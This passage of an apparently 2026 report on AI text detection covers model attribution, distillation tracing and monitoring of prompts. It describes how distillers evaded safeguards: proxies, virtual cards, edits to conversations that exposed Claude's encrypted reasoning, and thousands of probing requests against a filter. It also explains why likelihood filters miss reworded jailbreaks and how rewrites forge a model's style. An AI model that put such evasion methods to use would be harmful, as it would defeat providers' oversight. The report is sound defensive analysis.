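Detection should become harder as models write more like people, and Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text. A yes-or-no test flags some share of AI texts and some share of human texts, and TV is the largest gap between those shares that any possible test can achieve. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

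No detector can have a larger gap than the best possible test, so:

share of AI texts caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Applying the same limit at every threshold gives a ceiling on the AUC, which Sadasivan and colleagues call the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 for a TV of 0.2, 0.875 for a TV of 0.5, and 0.995 for a TV of 0.9.

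The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine how large the TV is in practice. Measured error rates give a lower bound, because the first inequality also works in reverse. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of AI texts and flagged 0.01% of human ones, so the TV for those texts must be about 0.97 or more. Pangram caught only 75% of the scientific imitations in Epoch AI's test, with no false positives, but even there the TV must be around 0.75 or higher, apart from sampling error. At a TV of 0.75, the ceiling on the AUROC is 0.97. This limit therefore doesn't explain current detectors' failures, at least on texts like these.

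The decline in detectability that Sadasivan and colleagues expected has also not appeared on ordinary prompts. Models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, yet detectors still catch nearly all of their unedited output. Companies train models to be useful, and useful prose need not have the statistics of human prose. A company that did train a model to match those statistics could still reduce the total variation distance between its output and human text.

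Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit applies to a sample of a given size, and that longer or repeated samples raise the TV. For example, a test that flags 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts, a gap of 0.2, is almost useless on a single text. But given 50 independent texts by the same author, it flags about 30 if the author is a model and about 20 if the author is human. An examiner who accuses only when the test flags at least 29 would catch 67% of the AI authors and wrongly accuse 0.8% of the human ones. For batches of 50, the TV is at least 0.84, so the ceiling on the AUROC is at least 0.98.

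The number of texts needed rises quickly as the gap between the flag rates for AI and human texts shrinks. If the test flagged 51% of AI texts and 49% of human ones, the examiner would need about 5,000 texts to do as well. A social media company might have that many from a suspicious network, but a teacher won't. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is wrong for a student whose natural style resembles a model's.

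### Human ideas in a model's words

The cases so far have a clear right answer, because a person or a model produced the whole text. Many real documents are mixtures. Desai and colleagues therefore asked separately who decided what each document would say and who chose the words. The table shows how accurately the models judged who chose the words in the study's sample of 860 documents.

| Detector | Fully human | AI ideas, human prose | Fully AI | Human ideas, AI prose |
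|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 96% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 95.8% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.6% | 100% | 96.9% | 76.9% |
| ProseLens, a trained detector | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 48.2% |

The texts in the last column are hard to classify partly because the benchmarks label human writing as AI text even when AI has only polished it very lightly. A detector that calls such a text human is marked wrong, although a person wrote nearly all of it.

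A document's content can also mislead a detector. A person's argument contains specific details that suggest human authorship, and these remain when a model polishes the wording. Opus sometimes reasoned that a document must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used this argument on human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. Dates had little effect on the overall results, though. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered the verdicts of three leading models no more than repeating the task did.

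The models were less accurate at identifying the source of the ideas when a person had written up a model's ideas. Fable correctly labelled the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of such texts, Opus in 64% and Argon in 30%. The percentages for this group are all multiples of two, which suggests that it contained only about 50 texts. These judgements are not yet reliable enough for a teacher who cares mainly about original thinking.

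Adam and colleagues report better results for a narrower definition. They call a text "polished" if a model has improved a human original, but exclude texts that barely changed and texts that changed so much that the model could have written them without the original. They measure change by the Levenshtein ratio, which reflects how many character insertions, deletions or replacements it takes to turn one version into the other. GPTZero correctly labelled 4,175 of 4,631 polished texts (90%). It labelled 247 of the rest AI-written, 205 human and four mixed. The ones it labelled human tended to be closer to their originals.

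Polishing a text with a model can change its meaning as well as its grammar. In one of the report's examples, a pupil's writing about a memoir contained many spelling mistakes. A model told only to polish the text added that the details "help paint a cozy, caring atmosphere", a point the pupil had not made. A model told to correct the spelling and grammar added no such comment, but it changed a remark about "the love of cooking" into a claim that the memoirist loved to cook.

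Detection companies classify text written by both a person and a model differently. GPTZero lists polished text as a kind of AI text. Pangram uses degrees of assistance, and counts adding details, adjusting the tone or restructuring as moderate assistance. It calls a text fully AI-generated if a model wrote the first version, even if a person edited it afterwards. A school might want to treat a student who used a model to improve their own draft differently from one who edited a model's draft, but the two essays could be too similar to show which student did what.

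Percentages are also ambiguous. Adam and colleagues point out that a score of 50% AI could mean high confidence that AI wrote half of the text, or 50% confidence that AI wrote all of it. Labels for single sentences are also less informative than they look. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes informal trials in which Pangram 4.1 gave unchanged sentences different labels when the surrounding text changed. The trials were not systematic, but they are a good reason not to treat one highlighted sentence as proof that a model wrote it.

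### False accusations

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Many of those detectors relied on likelihood, and people writing in a second language often use common, predictable words.

Later tests found far fewer false positives, although detector companies ran most of them. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero et al., 2026) reports none on the same 91 essays. With so few essays, the true rate could still be about 3%, and Pangram itself warns that developers can easily train on a public benchmark. In a larger set of tests, the company reports a false positive rate of 0.032% for non-native English and 0.01% in general. It also reran a public evaluation by Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to schools. Turnitin's detector had flagged 1.4% of essays by non-native writers and 1.3% of those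 by native writers, while Pangram's flagged 0.02% and none. If these figures are right, these products no longer have the large bias found in 2023, but an independent test would be more convincing.

Differences between products now matter more than that gap. If 10,000 non-native students each handed in one honest essay, there would be about 140 false accusations at Turnitin's rate and two at Pangram's. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* gives limited support for the low figure, describing a teacher's check in which Pangram rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's release as human.

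False positive rates also vary with the type of writing. Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.49% of poems, about 25 times its rate for academic prose. Its developers also warn of more false positives on bullet-point lists, technical manuals, reference sections and templated text. They acknowledge that a false accusation can damage a writer's reputation and cause emotional trauma. To reduce false accusations, GPTZero changes its less confident verdicts of "AI" or "mixed" to "human", which means it misses more AI text.

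Accusers don't always use a tested detector. In May 2026, people accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The writer was cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was "just a few months early", because the newest models are as accurate as specialised detectors. But the accuracy of later models doesn't make Claude's answer in May reliable. Anyone who asks a chatbot today still needs to know which model they are using, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, wrongly judged the prose of 14% of fully human documents to be AI-written.

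Records of how somebody wrote a text can help settle a dispute. Pangram offers a feature for Google Docs that replays the writing of a document and shows whether large parts were pasted in. This could help clear a student who wrote an essay gradually there. A student who drafted the essay in another program and pasted it in would look suspicious, so the replay is better for supporting an honest writer's account than for proving AI use.

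## Telling which model wrote a text

Somebody investigating a scam may know that a language model wrote the messages and want to know whose model it was, since the provider may have records of the account that requested the messages. A business paying for an expensive model may suspect that the service it uses is running a cheaper one. An AI company may want to know whether a competitor trained a model on its outputs.

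These people need different things from model attribution. The investigator may only need to know which laboratory made the model, but the business may have to distinguish two models from the same laboratory. The AI company already knows which model wrote the text and wants to know where that model got its style.

### Naming the laboratory

Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and op-eds, using the same 25 prompts for each genre. They then showed five models 2,542 texts, one at a time, and asked which model had written each, without giving a list of candidates.

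| Attributor | Right laboratory: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Right laboratory: other eight | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fable made only two mistakes on texts from the three largest laboratories. Both were on texts by other Claude models, so its success doesn't come from recognising its own family. Opus did equally well on op-eds in seven other languages. But nobody had edited or disguised the texts, and very few were shorter than 500 words.

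The models' explanations describe a recognisable style for each laboratory. GPT hedges its claims and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude ends its texts quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks and invents named sources for its news articles. A few find-and-replace commands could remove the punctuation habits, but the other habits would take more work to remove.

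Fable recognised nearly every Claude text, but its answer "Claude" was often wrong. It attributed 587 texts to Anthropic and was right for only 51% of them, because it also attributed about 18% of the other eight laboratories' texts to Anthropic. Those laboratories supplied most of the texts in the experiment. If they had supplied only 10% and Claude 30%, the answer "Claude" would have been right about 94% of the time.

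The exact model is much harder to name. Fable named the right one for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead, probably because it had seen little or no writing by the new models in training. Fable is therefore little help to a business that suspects it is getting the cheaper of two new models.

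### How ATLAS compares families of models

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a dedicated attributor called ATLAS. An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the families of models in its training texts, which may include quirks of one subject or one release. ATLAS instead learns to predict each family's writing, then checks which family's predictions fit a new text best. It works in four steps:

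1. The team took an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained a small add-on for each of five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Each add-on makes the model better at predicting text by that family.
2. For a new text, ATLAS calculates the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) with each add-on in turn.
3. At each token, it divides a family's probability by each rival's. It counts any ratio above 1 as 1, which is called clipping, and multiplies the results.
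4. It averages these token scores over the text and picks the family with the highest average.

For family k and its rivals j, the score for one token is:

score = product over all rivals of min(pₖ ÷ pⱼ, 1)

Suppose a ten-token text has two candidate model families, A and B. Nine tokens have a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. The tenth, an unusual name, has a probability of 0.001 under A and 0.5 under B. Multiplying the probabilities makes the text 13 times as likely under B, entirely because of the name. With clipping, A scores 1 on nine tokens and 0.002 on the tenth, an average of 0.90. B scores 0.67 on nine tokens and 1 on the tenth, an average of 0.70, so ATLAS picks A. The full method also repeats the calculation with the square, fourth and eighth roots of the scores, to soften the differences, and averages the four results.

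Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews written by one version of each model family. They tested it on two new genres, patent abstracts and forum questions, and on three later versions of each family. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same genres, same versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
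| New genres | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Later versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New genres and later versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

New genres hardly affected ATLAS's accuracy, although methods for attributing human writing became much less accurate when the topic changed. One reason may be that ATLAS had about 30,000 training texts from each model family, far more than most people ever write. Accuracy fell more on later versions of the models. Clipping helped most there, adding about five points compared with a plain average of log-probabilities.

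These texts were only 90 to 220 words long, much shorter than those in the experiment by Desai and colleagues. But ATLAS had an easier task, because it chose from five families and the right one was always on the list.

### Style inherited from another model

The same method can look for a model's teacher, the model whose outputs it learned from. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini alone, then tested it on six distilled models with known teachers. It attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the right teacher. The two models distilled from each teacher had different base models, so ATLAS could not have succeeded by recognising the base.

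An inherited style can also survive further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined models that various groups had trained further after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Its method picked the documented teacher from a list of candidates every time, using only the models' current outputs.

Choosing the teacher from a list of candidates gives a wrong answer if none of them was the teacher. Ko and colleagues therefore counted the texts that the plain Qwen model predicted at least as well as every one of the three add-ons did. Such texts made up at most 30% of the distilled models' output, but 68% and 75% of the output of two models with no reported distillation from the three families. Both of those models date from 2024, though, and newer models may resemble GPT or Claude for reasons other than distillation.

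A recent model that has never been distilled from another would be a better control but may be hard to find. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that most leading models may already have been distilled from each other. Its method compares a student with the same model before distillation, which helps separate what the teacher added from what was already there. An outsider can do this only if the earlier model is available.

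Without such a reference, a close match can mislead. ATLAS attributed 85% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude, but Fable correctly named Moonshot for 77% of a separate sample of K2.6 texts. K2.6 may well resemble Claude more than it resembles GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own.

### Why Kimi K3 passes for Claude

Fable correctly named Moonshot as the developer for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, but for none of the 75 texts by Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, a month after Fable's knowledge ends. Fable, Opus and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the K3 texts to Claude. They did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Distillation from Claude would explain this, but so would a habit of naming a familiar laboratory when the author is unfamiliar.

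Opus and Argon seem to have this habit. They attributed about nine in ten texts by an older model, Kimi K2, to Claude, although their explanations mentioned few of the traits that set Claude apart. Their explanations for K3's texts mentioned many more of these traits, including dry wit.

Desai and colleagues checked the resemblance with Burrows's Delta, which only compares measurements and so cannot favour a famous name. They used the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. K3 and GLM-5.3 were each closest to a Claude model, at a distance of 0.21 to 0.24. Earlier models from the same companies were at least 0.27 from any Claude or GPT model. For comparison, two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart, though this figure is somewhat inflated because averages from half as many texts are noisier. The resemblance is therefore real and not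 just a guess by the attributors.

The shift towards Claude could still have another cause, since recent models from several laboratories have moved towards the same dense prose. When Desai and colleagues adjusted for six measures of density, K3 was still closest to Claude, but only 48% of its shift towards Claude remained, compared with 71% for GLM-5.3. The six measures explain only 6% to 8% of the variation in most features, so the adjustment may have missed part of the general trend.

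External reports also point to distillation. In a joint advisory, US agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, reported a Moonshot campaign against Claude shortly before K3's release. Taken together, the evidence makes distillation the best explanation for K3, while falling back on a familiar name better explains the mistakes about Kimi K2. Style alone would not establish that K3 was distilled from Claude, because K3 could have picked up the same habits from Claude's writing on the web or from another model that had learned from Claude.

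Distillation doesn't always leave such a clear resemblance. Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models, but Fable named Alibaba as the developer for 89% of texts by Qwen3.6 27B. If Anthropic is right, Qwen learned from Claude without taking on much of its prose style, perhaps because the training concentrated on skills such as programming.

### Forged fingerprints

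Style can also be forged. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents. A small language model then rewrote each summary to pass as the work of each of the other three. The team tested the rewrites on four kinds of authorship classifier, three based on the language models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2 and a simpler one based on word frequencies. These classifiers, which the team had not used while developing the rewriter, averaged 86% accuracy on unaltered summaries.

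The attributors assigned the rewritten news summaries to the target model 70.2% of the time. The average over four kinds of document was 60.8%, compared with 33.1% for the best existing rewriting method. The attributors assigned 86% of the rewrites to a model other than the real author, so about a quarter of all rewrites were assigned to a model that was neither the author nor the target.

Claude was the hardest to imitate. Attempts succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three targets. The rate for Claude ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news.

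In another test, summaries by an open model, Gemma, passed as the work of a chosen commercial model 68% of the time, even though Gemma was among the attributors' candidate models. A dishonest service could therefore sell a cheap model's output as an expensive one's and still satisfy a customer who checks only the style.

However, the attributors had two disadvantages. They had trained only on unaltered summaries, and the work on human authors suggests that training on the rewrites would help if the rewriter were known. They also had to choose from a short list, which makes imitation easier, as it did for the people who imitated McCarthy. Adding Gemma to the list cut the success of the original news rewrites from 70% to 41%. Perhaps the rewriter, a small Gemma model, had left traces of its own style.

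### Code written by models

Models also have a recognizable style when they write code. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) trained a system that could tell which of four models wrote a piece of code, in four programming languages. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, cite an earlier classifier that identified with 95% accuracy which of five models wrote a C program, and lost only about seven points without the comments.

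Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether language models can tell which model wrote a piece of code without special training. They showed a model two solutions to the same Python problem, named the two models that had written them, and asked which solution one of them had written. Grok-Code-Fast-1 correctly identified Claude Haiku 4.5's code 82% of the time when the other solution was by DeepSeek-V3. Always picking the longer solution would have been right 89% of the time.

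In another pairing, GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick which of two solutions was by Claude Opus 4.6 and which was by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It was right 8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It could often tell the two styles apart but swapped the names, usually attributing to Claude the solution that contained a description of what the code does. Haiku included such descriptions in 98% of its solutions, but Opus did so in only seven of 257. An attributor with an outdated or mistaken idea of a model's style can therefore be consistently wrong.

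The team then removed comments, descriptions and type labels and gave the variables neutral names, without changing what the programs did. After this, ten of the 12 results they retested were close to chance, including several that had been well below it. A trained classifier still attributed 93% to 96% of the cleaned code correctly in pairs that included GPT-5, and 58% to 83% in the others. The code still contained evidence of its author, but the models had relied on more obvious cues.

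Newer models might do better, since most of those tested were small or fairly old, and the programs averaged only seven to 20 lines. A similar test on prose, with quotation marks, dashes and commas standardised, would show how much of Fable's 99.8% depends on them.

### From style to origin

A style match shows that a text resembles a model's known writing. The model may have written the text, but it may also have edited someone else's draft, or its output may have been used to train the model that wrote the text. A forger may also have imitated its style. A match gives an investigator good reason to ask a particular provider to check its records, but it doesn't establish where the text came from.

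A provider can have better evidence than an outsider who sees only the finished text, because it can record how the text was generated. *Every Step Counts* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. The researchers recorded how a model's confidence in earlier words changed as it added new ones. These records distinguished two versions of a model, trained in the same way from the same starting point, with an AUC of 0.82 on maths problems and 0.65 on programming tasks. A measure of how predictable the text was reached at most 0.52.

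A business that suspects a swapped model can send the same prompts to the service and directly to the laboratory, then compare as many answers as it can afford to collect. A clear mismatch would be stronger evidence than a match, because a dishonest service has a strong reason to imitate the original model's style, and an honest one has little reason to change it. A mismatch might still have an innocent explanation, such as different settings or hidden instructions, so the business should ask about those before accusing the service.

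## Monitoring the text that users send to a model

Banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another, so AI companies try to work out which accounts belong to the same people. They also try to recognise requests that have been reworded to get past a filter. Researchers have tested stylometry for linking accounts, and it worked well on people who write a lot, but the companies say they rely mainly on other evidence.

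### Matching accounts on underground forums

Criminals trade stolen card numbers and similar goods on underground forums, which usually forbid members to hold more than one account. Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, in *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014), used leaked databases from several such forums to test whether writing style reveals the duplicates. Their method turns an ordinary attributor into a tool for linking accounts:

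1. It sets one account aside and trains a classifier to tell all the others apart.
2. It gives the classifier the documents from the missing account. The right answer is not available, so the classifier has to spread its probability over the other accounts.
3. It repeats this for every account.
4. For each pair, it multiplies the average probability that A's documents belong to B by the average probability that B's belong to A. It reports the pairs that score above a threshold.

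Multiplying requires the resemblance to hold in both directions. Documents from many accounts might point to one account with a bland style, but that account's own documents can't point strongly to all of those accounts.

The team's main test used 179 accounts from two German forums, Carders and L33tCrew, including 28 pairs whose owners had registered on both forums with the same email address. At a threshold of 0.004, the method found 23 of the 28 pairs and reported four false ones. That threshold requires a probability of only about 6% in each direction, but a classifier guessing evenly among 178 accounts would give each 0.56%, for a score of about 0.00003. The same threshold gave 95% precision and 88% recall on 100 blogs by 50 people.

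People who reuse an email address are not trying very hard to keep their accounts separate, so the team also ran the method on 221 members of Carders alone. They investigated the 21 highest-scoring pairs by hand, comparing contact details, goods for sale and private messages. They judged that ten pairs each belonged to one person and three probably did. Two were unclear, and six were false or probably false matches. The 12 highest-scoring pairs were all true or probably true matches, so the method ranked pairs well, although nobody knows how many duplicate accounts it missed.

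Carders already had software that used browser cookies to detect members logging in to several accounts. It had linked 1,692 accounts into 400 groups, one of which contained 466 accounts. Afroz and colleagues suspect that some of the linked accounts belonged to different people who shared a computer or a proxy (a server that passes on other people's traffic), so technical evidence can also produce false links.

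### Why prompts are harder to link

The method needs a lot of text. Attribution on the forums stopped improving at about 4,500 words per author, and the team left out accounts with less. Only 179 of the 882 active accounts with an email address found on both German forums had enough. A chatbot user whose messages average 30 words would need to send 150 of them to reach that length. Other versions of the method may need less text. In *Hi Doppelgänger*, Pennekamp, Henze and colleagues (2019) adapted it to short comments on three news sites and found the results promising.

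Much of what people send to a model is also not their own writing. Forum traders also pasted in lists of goods, and the classifier confused members who sold the same things. The team therefore deleted repeated sentence patterns that contained no verb. That works for card numbers but not for the emails, essays and articles that people paste into a chatbot. A program that compared whole messages might link two students because both had pasted in the same chapter.

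Translated and AI-written prompts raise another problem, because they carry the style of the tool that produced them. The team got no meaningful results on a forum where members wrote Hindi in Latin letters, because they had no software to label the parts of speech in that text. A character-based method wouldn't need such software, but it could still mistake two people who use the same translator for one person.

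Overdorf and Greenstadt found that attribution is harder when the setting changes, but Doppelgänger Finder can still work. In *Blogs and Twitter Feeds*, an extended version of it matched blogs to Twitter feeds among 15 authors with 89% accuracy, compared with 25% for standard attribution. But an AI company would have to distinguish among far more customers.

Scale may be the biggest difference. The 179 forum accounts form 15,931 pairs, and four of those were false matches, a rate of 0.025%. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, which would produce about 126 million false matches at the same rate. With a threshold ten times higher, the forum test produced only one false match but found just 11 of the 28 real pairs. At that lower rate, a million accounts would still produce about 31 million false matches. Scores change as the number of candidates grows, so these figures aren't forecasts,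 but they suggest that comparing every account with every other is hopeless. Comparing a million accounts with one banned account would produce about 250 false matches at the original rate, few enough to check against other evidence.

### How companies trace distillation campaigns

The most detailed public reports of linking are about distillation without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many may have looked unremarkable on their own. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven laboratories. The table combines the evidence from both reports.

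| Evidence | What linked or identified the accounts | What operators did to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Related IP addresses and shared infrastructure | Used residential proxies, which send traffic through home connections |
| Payment | The same payment methods on different accounts | Paid with virtual cards |
| Account and request data | Details matching the public profiles of a laboratory's staff | Registered with disposable email addresses |
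| Timing | Synchronised traffic, and activity that fitted a company's product plans | None reported |
| Text | Variations of one prompt, repeated tens of thousands of times | Mixed in requests from unrelated customers |

The evidence from text comes from what the requests have in common, not from anybody's writing style. In the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, software inserted a fixed instruction into every request. Matching that instruction identifies the software, whoever wrote the rest of the message. The operators could have a language model reword the instruction each time, but thousands of accounts would still be asking for the same narrow set of skills.

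Neither report mentions comparing how users write. The February one refers to "behavioral fingerprinting" without explaining it, which could include style. But style would often identify individual writers when the monitor needs to know who controls the account, because one account may carry the words of many people. Anthropic found an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. Even perfect authorship attribution would have traced those requests to many unconnected writers and missed the organisation forwarding them.

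Network evidence can also make unrelated users look connected. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so using the same proxy doesn't prove that users have the same purpose. Such errors matter because companies ban accounts in groups. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI statement, OpenAI removes whole networks at once and has banned up to tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

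Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's measure, the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted, which are pieces of the working Claude produces before it answers. Some of the new defences restrict what all customers can do, whether or not Anthropic suspects them, so the fall does not mean that Anthropic now detects 90% to 99% of the accounts involved.

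One of these restrictions shows how they can inconvenience other users. Claude's reasoning reaches customers in encrypted form, and distillers had found that editing earlier parts of a conversation could make the model reveal that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on several models, accounts created since 31 August 2026 now lose the reasoning if they make such edits, and on the newest models all accounts do. The company acknowledges that the edits have legitimate uses and that some developers will have to change their software.

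All these figures and accusations come from companies that compete with the laboratories they name. Outsiders can't check the claims without the account records, which contain other people's data.

### Prompts altered to get past a filter

Users can easily evade a filter for forbidden words by changing the words. Some early automated methods instead added strings of near-gibberish that happened to make a model comply. In 2023, Jain and colleagues, and separately Alon and Kamfonas, studied defending against these with likelihood filters, which use a language model to measure how surprising a prompt is and reject it above a threshold, much as the smoothness test checks for clumsy disguises.

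The usual measure is perplexity. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 40 and 20 garbled ones with a perplexity of 10,000. Perplexity averages on a logarithmic scale, so the figure for the whole prompt is:

exp((180 × ln 40 + 20 × ln 10,000) ÷ 200) ≈ 70

A filter that rejects anything above 100 would pass this prompt, but the garbled part would stand out if the filter checked 20 tokens at a time.

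Likelihood filters caught garbled text but missed fluent rewordings, which contain nothing improbable to flag, whatever window is chosen. Language models exposed the same weakness in methods for detecting disguised writing. A strict threshold also risks flagging innocent users who paste in computer code or write in a language that the filter's model predicts poorly.

Filters are now built to identify what a request is for. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A small program called a probe screens every exchange using Claude's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines both the user's messages and Claude's replies. Because the probe needs little computation, the system adds only about 1% to the computing required.

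This design uses the fact that a disguised request must still be clear enough for the model to act on. The model's internal state should therefore carry some sign of what it has understood, and the reply may be clear even if the request is obscure. Anthropic reports that the system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any it had tested. When it published the result, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

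An attacker who can keep trying can practise on the real filter. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A provider can respond by limiting such attempts or charging for them. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning now face tighter usage limits, and since September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. Charges could discourage distillers, much as the cost of each added word limited Dalvi and colleagues' spammer. But honest customers also pay when the filter blocks their requests by mistake, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out.

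Some requests are dangerous only because of who is asking. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Its biological filter let most of this through by design, because the researchers' intent wasn't clear from the text. The company concludes that it also needs evidence about accounts and institutions.

### A threshold for a million accounts

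Some abuse can't be detected from a single conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic found an app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps that promised users real people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and the deception was clear only across the whole operation. A provider therefore has to decide how much suspicious activity on one account should trigger a review.

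Suppose 100 of a million accounts are abusing a model. Every account sends 200 requests a month, and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests. Radar Digital reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's distillation filter. Of each abusive account's requests, 20 are abusive, and they are disguised well enough that the filter catches only 30% of them. The results for abusive accounts count only flags on abusive requests. If the flags are independent, the results depend on the threshold as follows.

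| Flags needed for a review | Abusive accounts found | Innocent accounts reviewed | Share of reviewed accounts that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 181,000 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 99 | 17,500 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 96 | 1,130 | 8% |
| 4 | 89 | 55 | 62% |
| 5 | 76 | 2 | 97% |

Requiring five flags per account looks excellent. A filter that misses most abusive requests still finds three quarters of the abusive accounts, because flags accumulate over a month.

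But false flags tend to fall on the same people. Suppose that 1,000 of the innocent users are toxicologists, security researchers and others whose work resembles the abuse, and that the filter flags 5% of their requests. The overall false positive rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.105%, but about 974 of the 1,000 would reach five flags, and only 7% of the reviewed accounts would be abusive. A company that tested its filter only on average traffic would miss this problem. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says that Anthropic's filters have a history of flagging legitimate requests.

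Adding a different kind of evidence would help much more than raising the threshold further, which would do little because the same people would keep collecting flags. Suppose 80% of the abusive accounts share a payment method or network with an already banned account, compared with 1% of innocent accounts. Requiring this link as well as five flags would leave about 61 abusive accounts and ten innocent ones. Writing style could serve as the extra evidence when an account has enough text, provided the style comparison doesn't just pick up the subject matter that triggered the filter.

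### What linking costs the users

Linking accounts can stop a banned user from returning, and it has exposed campaigns that no single account would have revealed. It also threatens people who keep accounts separate for good reasons. Alice might use one account for her job and another, under a false name, to ask about whistleblowing law. If the provider links them by style, its records connect her name to her questions, and a data breach or court order could reveal that connection to her employer. A false link could lead the employer to attribute the questions to a colleague who has never thought of complaining.

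Alice can avoid some other forms of tracking with a new email address, a proxy and a virtual card. Distillers use the same tools, so her caution may make her look suspicious. Anthropic says it can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. A dissident in one of those countries could then have to choose between giving a real name and losing access.

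Investigations also affect people who never chose to deal with the provider. The conversations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of their users. The laboratories caused that exposure, but tracing the campaigns meant that Anthropic saw some of this private material.

Some technical limits protect users. On Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so a leaked transcript doesn't expose private information in the reasoning. Linked accounts belong to the same registered organisation, so linking them doesn't require guessing who wrote what. This limits what other customers can read, but it doesn't limit what the provider can infer. Agreements under which a provider does not retain a customer's text protect users further, because the provider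 can't later compare the style of text it hasn't stored. However, Anthropic lists the abuse of such agreements among the ways that state-linked researchers evade its controls.

Afroz and colleagues concluded from their own success that people need better tools to disguise their style. Language models can now do this, but a user who asks a hosted model to rewrite a message gives the provider the original. A user who wants to hide her style from the provider would do better to run a small model on her own computer, and Wang's experiments suggest that such a model would be good enough.

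## Monitoring the text that a model produces

A stylometrist sees only the finished text, but a company that runs a language model controls how the model picks each word, can keep a copy of everything it writes, and can retrain it. These powers give the company better evidence, but careless retraining can destroy some of it.

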